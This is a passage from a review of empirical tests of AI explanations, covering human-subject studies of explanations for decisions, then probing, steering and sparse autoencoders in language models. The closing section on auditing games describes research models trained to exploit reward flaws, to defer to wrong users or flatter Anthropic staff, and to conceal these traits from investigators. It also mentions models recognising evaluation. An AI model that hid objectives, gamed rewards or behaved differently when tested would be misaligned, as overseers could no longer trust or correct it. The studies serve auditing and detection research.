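The experiment had no group without a heat map, so it cannot show whether the worst heat maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. The simulated AI also followed one simple rule and was always right. With a real model, a faithful explanation might highlight something irrelevant to the true answer, and people might find that harder to learn from.

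### Transparent models and unusual apartments

Some researchers prefer to use a model that people can read instead of explaining an opaque one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. A linear model's coefficients give all the information an attribution would. The model's predictions were the same in all four conditions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

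In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But on ordinary apartments, their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its coefficients. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants were.

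People who saw eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model than people in the other conditions. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar limit. In its study of 1,000 people, participants worked out the outputs of simple models less accurately as the number of operations increased.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

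Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The coefficients may have distracted people from the strange layout. People's guesses about the model may also have influenced their own price estimates. Those who could not see the coefficients wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the unusual number of bathrooms, so their guesses of its prediction were too low. Predicting the model less accurately may have helped them estimate the price better, because their low guesses pulled their own estimates in the right direction.

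The later experiments support parts of this account. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected the errors as well as the others did. In the fourth, people were not asked to guess the model's output, but those who saw the coefficients still corrected less, so the guess cannot be the only cause. The difference disappeared when a message warned participants about the unusual layout. A lender could similarly warn its staff about applicants who are unlike the people in the training data, whether or not it shows them an explanation.

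### Does predicting the model forecast better decisions?

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a prediction task with a real decision on the same material. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right three quarters of the time. Its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

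In the prediction task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw it without any, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this AI after the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
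| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this AI after the decision task | 37% | 63% |

Results on the prediction task did not indicate that similar meals would help people catch the AI's errors. Preferences were also misleading, because people who made real decisions preferred the ingredient lists even though these made them more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Overall, explanations raised the accuracy of decisions from 68% with the recommendation alone to 74% (p = 0.02).

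Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task demands more attention, because people must study the explanation to predict the AI but can judge a meal after only glancing at the recommendation. In a small follow-up consistent with this idea, 11 people thought aloud while making the real decision, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through each choice may have forced them to pay attention.

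The groups were small, though Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. A bigger limitation is that people could still see the explanations while they predicted the AI's answers. A stricter test, in which people must apply what they have learned to new cases without seeing explanations, might have favoured the similar meals.

A broader comparison also suggests that the two kinds of task measure different things. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for images. Benefits were more common when people had to predict or assess the AI than when they had to classify the image with its help. Heat maps usually helped people assess the AI when it was wrong, but helped them classify images when it was right. The review did not exclude studies for weak methods, and the tasks varied widely, so these are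 rough patterns.

A well-controlled prediction test can show that people learned something from an explanation about how the model treats cases like those in the test. Baer and colleagues call this a minimal requirement, arguing that explanations that fail it are unlikely to improve decisions. The apartment and meal experiments show that this isn't a general rule, though it is plausible for decisions that depend on anticipating the model. In the apartment experiment, people who could not see the coefficients were worse at predicting the two-feature model but better at correcting its worst error. In the meal experiment, the similar meals improved decisions without improving predictions. For an engineer who must decide which cases a model can handle alone, predicting its output is a large part of the job, so a failed prediction test is a good reason to look for another explanation. A doctor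 who sees the model's answer anyway mainly needs to know when it is wrong.

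## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

A doctor who has already seen a model's answer benefits from an explanation only if it leads to better decisions than the answer alone. Testing this requires measuring the accuracy of people alone, the model alone, people who see the model's prediction, and people who see the prediction with an explanation. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the explanation. The accuracy of people alone and of the model alone shows whether combining them is worthwhile.

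Experiments often leave out a condition in which people see the model's prediction without an explanation. In 2018, Scott Lundberg and co-authors asked five anaesthetists to use records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than on their own. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody saw the prediction alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prediction.

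### Complementary performance

A person and a model achieve complementary performance if together they are more accurate than either alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for this in earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. In every study they tabulated, the model alone did better than the team. The table lists five of these studies.

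| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with explained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing income from census data (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of meals (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Anticipating low oxygen in surgery (AUC, higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimating apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

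A website that wanted to remove fake reviews would have done better to let the model decide.

As the random heatmap for these reviews suggested, an explanation can improve the team's results just by persuading people to agree with an accurate model. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $p$. An explanation makes people accept its correct answers more often by $a$ and its wrong answers more often by $b$. The team's accuracy then changes by

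$$pa - (1 - p)b.$$

If an explanation makes people more likely to accept a model's answers, by the same amount whether the answers are right or wrong, their accuracy rises whenever the model's accuracy $p$ is above one half. Accepting a model's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance, and it hardly lowers people's measured accuracy in an experiment with a very accurate model.

### When people and the model are equally good

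Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model had similar accuracy. Some online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, the task that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants learned the right answer after each question. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by always following the model.

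About 100 people worked under each condition. Some had no help, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted either the words LIME scored highest or a phrase one of the researchers had picked. The explanations for the LSAT questions were short written arguments, partly taken from a test-preparation book.

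On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the model's recommendation and confidence. On all three tasks, people with this help outperformed both people alone and the model alone. But adding an explanation of the recommended answer made no significant difference on any task (p = 0.24 for beers, 0.22 for books and 0.64 for the LSAT), and highlights chosen by a person were no better than LIME's.

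These averages combine two effects that largely cancel. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The model was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so by the formula above, a gain of one point on those reviews offsets a loss of just over five points on the other eight. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the model less because most of its mistakes about books were obvious.

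Any explanation also had to improve on the confidence score, which was already useful. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and on 18 of the 25 where it was least confident. A participant could reach 90% accuracy by following the model on the 25 most confident reviews and judging 21 of the other 25 correctly.

### Heat maps and similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared heat maps with a simpler explanation in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They showed 320 laypeople a photograph, a model's label for it and the model's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One task used ImageNet, which has photographs of 1,000 kinds of things, and the other used dog breeds.

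Some participants also saw a heat map, made either by Grad-CAM or by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the model's answer. Others saw the three training photographs with the same label that most resembled the image. Another group saw a placebo, a map of the most eye-catching object made without using the model.

The model had labelled a third of the test images correctly and another third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the model fail. The table gives participants' average accuracy in per cent.

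| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Placebo map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people who saw similar photographs did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM or the placebo. In one case the model labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and photographs of real lorikeets, with blue and orange plumage, exposed the mistake. On dog breeds, people who saw either similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score. The wrong label was often a breed that laypeople cannot tell from the right one, so the similar photographs seemed to confirm it.

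The result for dogs changes if the model is right as often as it would be in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy in that case by leaving out the adversarial images and weighting the others by how common they are in the full collection. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence, with no person involved, was right on 81.1% of dog images. People who saw similar photographs reached 82.9%, and every other group did worse than the rule. Most explanations made people accept more labels, which reduces accuracy when two thirds of the labels are wrong and improves it when most are right. The same explanation can therefore look harmful or useful depending on the mix of test cases.

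On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people with only the confidence score and 88.8% for people with the best heat map. But people with any of the three kinds of map, including the placebo, were more accurate than the rule by about 6 to 8 points, so much of the benefit did not depend on the map describing the model.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three common automatic scores, which are higher when a heat map falls on the labelled object, predicted people's accuracy on each image. The correlations were weak, between −0.12 and 0.22. The researchers calculated them only for images that the model had classified correctly, so the result does not show whether the scores predict how well people catch the model's mistakes.

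### Three studies of fraud detection

Professionals might use explanations better than laypeople. Three studies tested this on fraud detection, all co-written by employees of Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Feedzai would presumably benefit if explanations worked, so the negative results below do not obviously serve its interests.

In the first study, *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three experienced analysts who review purchases for an online retailer. The retailer's model handles clear cases automatically, so the analysts mainly see the uncertain ones. They first decided from the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score as well, and finally with an attribution listing six features. Half of the purchases were fraudulent.

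Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, on purchases the analysts had not seen before. They made it more realistic by using the actual fraud rate of 15% and letting analysts pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

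They replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost. Blocking a genuine purchase carries a 50% risk of losing the sale and a 10% risk of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth about three times the price. The expected cost is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.8$ times the price. Missing a fraud costs three times the price, which is nearly four times the cost of blocking a genuine purchase. The measure adds up these costs and divides them by what the retailer would earn from its genuine customers if it made every decision correctly.

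| Information shown | Accuracy, first study (%) | Accuracy, second study (%) | Money lost, second study (%) | Seconds per decision, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 51.0 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 51 |
| The same with SHAP | 59.7 | 81.9 | 9.7 | 67 |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 66 |
| The same with LIME | 58.6 | 83.2 | 11.6 | 58 |
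| The same with random features | not tested | 82.7 | 9.0 | 56 |
| The same with irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2 | 9.7 | 62 |

The risk score had opposite effects in the two studies. It made analysts less accurate in the first, where explanations seemed to recover much of the loss, and more accurate in the second, where explanations added nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not, so neither study found a significant effect of explanations on accuracy.

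The different fraud rates alone cannot explain this reversal. With the first study's error rates and 15% fraud, accuracy would be 77% with the data alone and 72% with the score, so the score would still appear to reduce accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual fraud rate made the analysts' decisions worse because it didn't match what they expected. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the drop in the first study had a p-value of 0.08.

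Accuracy is also a poor measure at a realistic fraud rate. Someone who approved every purchase would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would catch no fraud. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy and the largest financial loss, because they blocked fewer genuine purchases but missed more fraud than analysts who saw only the score. The difference in money lost was not significant, but a retailer that chose an explanation method by accuracy could choose the one that loses the most money.

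The analysts were significantly slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score and 36% with LIME. They noticed that the placebos were poor and rated the information in them much lower, but decided about as well with them as with real explanations.

Only three analysts took part, so the results are weak evidence about differences between people. The researchers tested SHAP first and the placebos last, so some of the extra time analysts took with SHAP may be due to unfamiliarity. Each condition covered 500 purchases, so the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is roughly 5 points, and a small benefit remains possible.

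The third study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a better version of the Shapley value would help. It compared eight versions, including marginal and conditional values, which differ in what replaces an absent feature. The interface was otherwise the same, and some cases had no explanation. The researchers collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a real fraud dataset and four public ones about credit, income and health in pregnancy.

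No version significantly improved accuracy. Three versions clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For a typical version, the odds of a correct decision could plausibly be anywhere from a third lower to nearly 50% higher, so the study cannot rule out a useful improvement from any one version.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether standard automatic scores predicted people's reactions. Deletion and insertion scores, stability and similar measures did not correlate positively with how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. People tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although many researchers assume that short explanations are easier to use. These results count against using the scores as a substitute for asking users. The scores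 may still be sound measures of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a bad prediction should make people less confident.

### Clinicians with accurate and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw some predictions from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations based on the patients' images, and 231 saw them without explanations.

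Patient Safety Learning's summary of the results, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw the standard model with explanations. The comparison is with clinicians who had no model, so it doesn't show what the explanations added. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent this. Explanations could in principle be especially useful with a biased model, because they can show the doctor that it relies on something irrelevant, but the clinicians evidently either did not notice this or did not act on it.

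A recent review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment that separates the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Only the gain from the prediction was significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for part of either gain. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

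### Pooled evidence on people and models

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, a model alone and the two together. An effect size is one measured comparison, and an experiment with several conditions contributes several.

On average, combinations of people and models did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, reports that combinations did best when people alone outperformed the model, and on tasks that involved creating content. The average result supports the objection by Bansal and colleagues that a team can beat the unaided person and still be worse than the model. It does not measure the value of explanations, because it compares teams with their better member rather than teams with and without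 explanations. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. Models have become much stronger since then, so a person is now likely to worsen the model's results on more tasks.

### Explanations trained on people's decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to improve people's decisions, which the methods tested so far were not designed to do. Two of the researchers, Ziyang Guo and Jessica Hullman, had earlier used decision theory to work out how to calculate an explanation's value. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. The human texts were Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 rewrote each one to produce the AI texts.

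The explanations are lists of features to look for, such as "Look for em dashes", and never include a verdict. Shu and colleagues chose this format so that people would not simply adopt the model's answer. The training had three steps.

1. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw texts with explanations by GPT, Claude or Gemini. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, about what guessing would give.
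2. They trained a small predictor to estimate, from a text and an explanation, how likely a person is to answer "AI".
3. They trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write explanations that, according to the predictor, would lead people to the right answer.

The reward in the last step was $\log q$, where $q$ is the predicted probability that a person decides correctly. The logarithm penalizes badly misleading explanations especially heavily, since a fall in $q$ from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the reward far more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

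Shu and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,277 new volunteers to one of seven conditions and collected 14,789 decisions on new texts. The table shows six of these conditions. The figures for explanations trained on preferences and on the model's own accuracy are raw percentages, and the others are estimates that adjust for differences between texts and participants.

| Explanation | People's accuracy (%) |
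|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| From Qwen without extra training | 51.2 |
| Trained on which explanations people prefer | 54.3 |
| Trained to make the model's own answer correct | 54.7 |
| Trained on decisions by a language model playing the reader | 55.2 |
| Trained on people's decisions | 63.8 |

Most of the improvement came from AI-written texts, where accuracy rose from 45.4% without an explanation to 60.8%. The other explanations tended to point out signs of human authorship whether a human or an AI had written the text. The method also worked on a second task, identifying the party of a speaker in the US Congress. People scored 50.7% without explanations, 51.2% with explanations from a carefully prompted model, and 61.7% with explanations from a trained model.

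People chose the explanations trained on preferences over the originals 62% of the time, but those explanations were of little help in making decisions. In earlier experiments on predicting a model, people's ratings of explanations were similarly poor guides to how much the explanations helped.

Language models were poor substitutes for human readers because they were too good at the task. Given the same explanations, Qwen was right 76.4% of the time and people were right 51.3% of the time. Shu and colleagues think Qwen could already recognise AI-written text. An explanation that reminds an expert of something they already know may mean nothing to a layperson, so training on Qwen's decisions rewarded explanations that people could not use.

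The improvement is large, but the result falls well short of complementary performance. Shu and colleagues trained the model to give its own verdict, which was right 85.6% of the time. A person who followed that verdict would have done far better than one who read the best explanations. No condition showed people the verdict alone.

The explanations may also have worked by hinting at the answer. For AI-written texts, 81% of the trained explanations pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. Readers may have learned something about how to judge a text, or just followed the hint. Testing them afterwards on new texts without explanations would help to distinguish these possibilities. The distinction matters because the same training could make people accept wrong answers if someone rewarded that instead. Li and Yin (2024), cited by Shu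 and colleagues, altered attributions to steer people towards chosen decisions.

The experiment's conditions did not all run at the same time, so the groups may have differed despite the random assignment. The predictor also overestimated how accurate people would be with the trained explanations, predicting 71.2% when the actual figure was 63.7%. It did not overestimate their accuracy with explanations from the other training methods. Qwen had probably learned to exploit some of the predictor's mistakes, so training it for longer against the same predictor might not help people any further.

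### Reducing overreliance

To keep people from accepting bad advice, Bansal and colleagues tested adaptive explanations, which give arguments for only the recommended answer when the model's confidence is high and for two answers when it is low. People agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. After rejecting a wrong answer to an LSAT question, they also had to choose the right one from the remaining options.

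Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they see or accept the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that these designs can reduce overreliance. Shu and colleagues note that users gave the most beneficial design in that study the worst ratings, so a company choosing designs by user satisfaction would probably reject it. A simple warning that a case is unusual can also help, as it did in the experiment on apartment prices.

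Reducing overreliance improves decisions only if people keep accepting good advice. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a warning makes people accept its wrong answers 10 percentage points less often. Their accuracy rises by 1.6 points. If the warning also makes them accept correct answers 2 points less often, they lose 1.7 points and end up slightly worse off. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw the placebo map rejected more labels than the other groups and so caught many of the model's errors, but over all the images they did no better than people who saw only the confidence score.

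### Whether the method, the interface or the task is to blame

The negative results could mean that attributions are the wrong kind of information. An attribution shows which inputs produced a prediction, but a doctor or fraud analyst wants to know whether the prediction is right. The attribution helps them judge this only if they can recognise a bad reason, and the clinicians with the biased model could not. The fraud experiment fits this account, because random features helped the analysts as much as SHAP did.

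But replacing the attributions did not solve the problem. Explanations written by people failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and eight different Shapley formulas made no clear difference to accuracy in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study. More faithful attributions are therefore unlikely to be enough for these tasks.

In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the fraud analysts asked for an interface that let them check the listed features against the transaction without scrolling and showed how accurate the explanations had been on earlier cases. One analyst ignored explanations that didn't make sense, while another checked every one. The analysts normally get regular feedback on their mistakes, but the experiment provided none. With time and feedback they might have learned which explanations deserved attention, although Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every question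 and still found no benefit.

The choice of task may matter most. Fraud analysts mainly review purchases about which the model is unsure, and they can already see the transaction details that an explanation mentions. An attribution of an uncertain score therefore repeats evidence that was not enough to settle the case. For the beer and book reviews, Guo and colleagues found in their reanalysis that explanations could add little to people's unaided decisions. For the AI-written texts, people were guessing while a trained model was right 86% of the time. There was much more useful information for an explanation to provide, and explanations trained to provide it helped.

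These experiments also test only whether explanations help someone decide a case when they already have the model's answer. An engineer looking for a hidden fault in a model wants to know how it will behave on other inputs. One prediction and its confidence score give little information about that, so an explanation could add more for the engineer than for a fraud analyst deciding a case.

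## End-task tests of methods that look inside language models

An engineer looking for a hidden fault in a language model can examine its internal activity as well as its inputs. The model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes new activations from the previous layer's. Researchers score parts of this activity, much as feature attribution methods score words or pixels, to try to find which parts produce a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. These scores can mislead for the same causal reasons as scores for words or pixels, even though researchers can intervene on every part of the network.

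### What probing and patching show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the prompt or the output from the activations at one layer. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about that property, but later layers may not use it. To find out whether they do, researchers change part of the activations and rerun the model. They can set that part to zero or to an average value (ablation), or replace it with the values it had on a different prompt (activation patching).

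Suppose a model has two internal parts, $H_1$ and $H_2$, which are both on for harmful prompts and off for harmless ones. The table shows the result each test of $H_1$ would give in three invented models.

| The model refuses if | Accuracy of a probe on $H_1$ | Harmless prompt, $H_1$ switched on | Harmful prompt, $H_1$ switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_2$ is on | 100% | Complies | Refuses |
| Either part is on | 100% | Refuses | Refuses |
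| Both parts are on | 100% | Complies | Complies |

The probe gives the same result for all three models, although the first does not use $H_1$. In the second model, switching $H_1$ on is sufficient for refusal but not necessary, so a researcher who only tried ablation would conclude that $H_1$ has no role. In the third, $H_1$ is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who only switched it on would make the same mistake.

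In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's ladder of causation to work out what such experiments establish. Their main example is refusal. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer and let $y$ record whether the model refuses.

- Association: researchers check whether $h$ predicts refusal, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it does, they can say that refusal is decodable from this layer. They cannot say that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may represent some other concept that affects both $h$ and $y$.
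- Intervention: researchers replace $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, let the rest of the computation run, and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the usual refusal rate. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts. It does not show that the layer is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).
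- Counterfactual: researchers take one jailbroken prompt $x_0$, with which the model complied, and look for a value $\tilde{h}$ that would have made it refuse. Finding one supports a conclusion about that run of the model, but not about other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for the last case as they describe it, because a researcher can save the failed run, fix any random choices, change $h$ and run the model again. The network then serves as its own structural causal model. It is harder to tell whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To test that, a researcher would have to know which activations represent that recognition and change only those, and rerunning the model does not identify them.

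The same difficulty affects steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour. If adding $v$ makes the model refuse more often, $v$ can be used to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues point out that $v$ may still mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

It also affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's encoder $\phi$ turns activations $a$ into a few active features, its decoder $\psi$ turns them back, and training in the simplest version minimises

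$$E\big[\lVert a - \psi(\phi(a)) \rVert^2\big] + \lambda \lVert \phi(a) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features at once. Different sets of features can score about equally well, so a low value does not show that the SAE has found the concepts the model uses. Researchers usually have a language model write a description of each feature, then test whether the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. This evidence is also associational, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which even random structure got high scores.

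They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. The estimate depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare an SAE with, so end-task tests measure whether SAE features help with some task more than a simpler method does.

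In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test on Gemma 2, a small open model. The task was to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations. They expected a probe built from a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

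They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for a harmless task, such as counting its words. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

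The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did much worse, even on the training data. Probes with around 20 features classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

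The SAE did not capture some of the relevant information at all. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. On familiar test prompts it scored only 0.002 lower, so testing only on those would have made the loss seem negligible.

Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be one that the SAE failed to capture because it learned some of those concepts badly or missed them. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case using fewer features would not favour the real ones. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The linear probe was also nearly perfect, so no SAE could have beaten it by much.

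The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on new prompts.

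Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using many datasets and including cases with little training data, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but logistic regression on the activations did better on average under every condition. The researchers also tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of simple methods improved results. This test is more generous to SAEs because they only need to help occasionally, but adding them gave no consistent improvement over combining the simple methods alone.

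According to Smith and colleagues, researchers could also find faults in datasets without an SAE, just by running an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of text and reading the passages to which it responded most strongly. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a good baseline. Earlier successes therefore call for caution. Kantamneni and colleagues list three, including one in which removing SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). Each studied a single example, and the baselines varied in quality.

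Smith and colleagues cite another negative result, on steering, from Wu and co-authors' 2025 benchmark AxBench. SAEs also failed to beat a simpler method when Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release, from recognising that it was being tested. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the best method was a steering vector computed from the difference between a single pair of prompts.

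The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. A linear probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought to look for it. An SAE needs no labels and may reveal a feature that nobody expected. Google DeepMind similarly describes SAEs as powerful for discovery but recommends a purpose-built dataset once there is a clear thing to study. Tasks that require finding a secret planted in a model test discovery, while probing tasks with known labels do not.

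### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden trait into a model and challenge investigators to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewards it and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective. This shows that such an audit can succeed, but comparing four teams on one model gives only weak evidence of which tools made the difference. The teams also cannot repeat the game once they know the answer.

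Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 traits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as deferring to users who are wrong and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each trait by training the model either on conversations that display it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training only had the models imitate answers that reveal nothing, while the harsher training also penalised confessions. This gave 56 models.

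The investigator could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In most conditions the investigator had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The investigator ran 16 times on each combination of model and tool. The table gives some of the success rates over all 56 models.

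| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Text completion with an assistant model | 58.0 |
| User sampling with an assistant model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with an assistant model | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. These tools were useless when the investigator had to think of the inputs itself, but very useful when an assistant model generated varied inputs and returned all the results.

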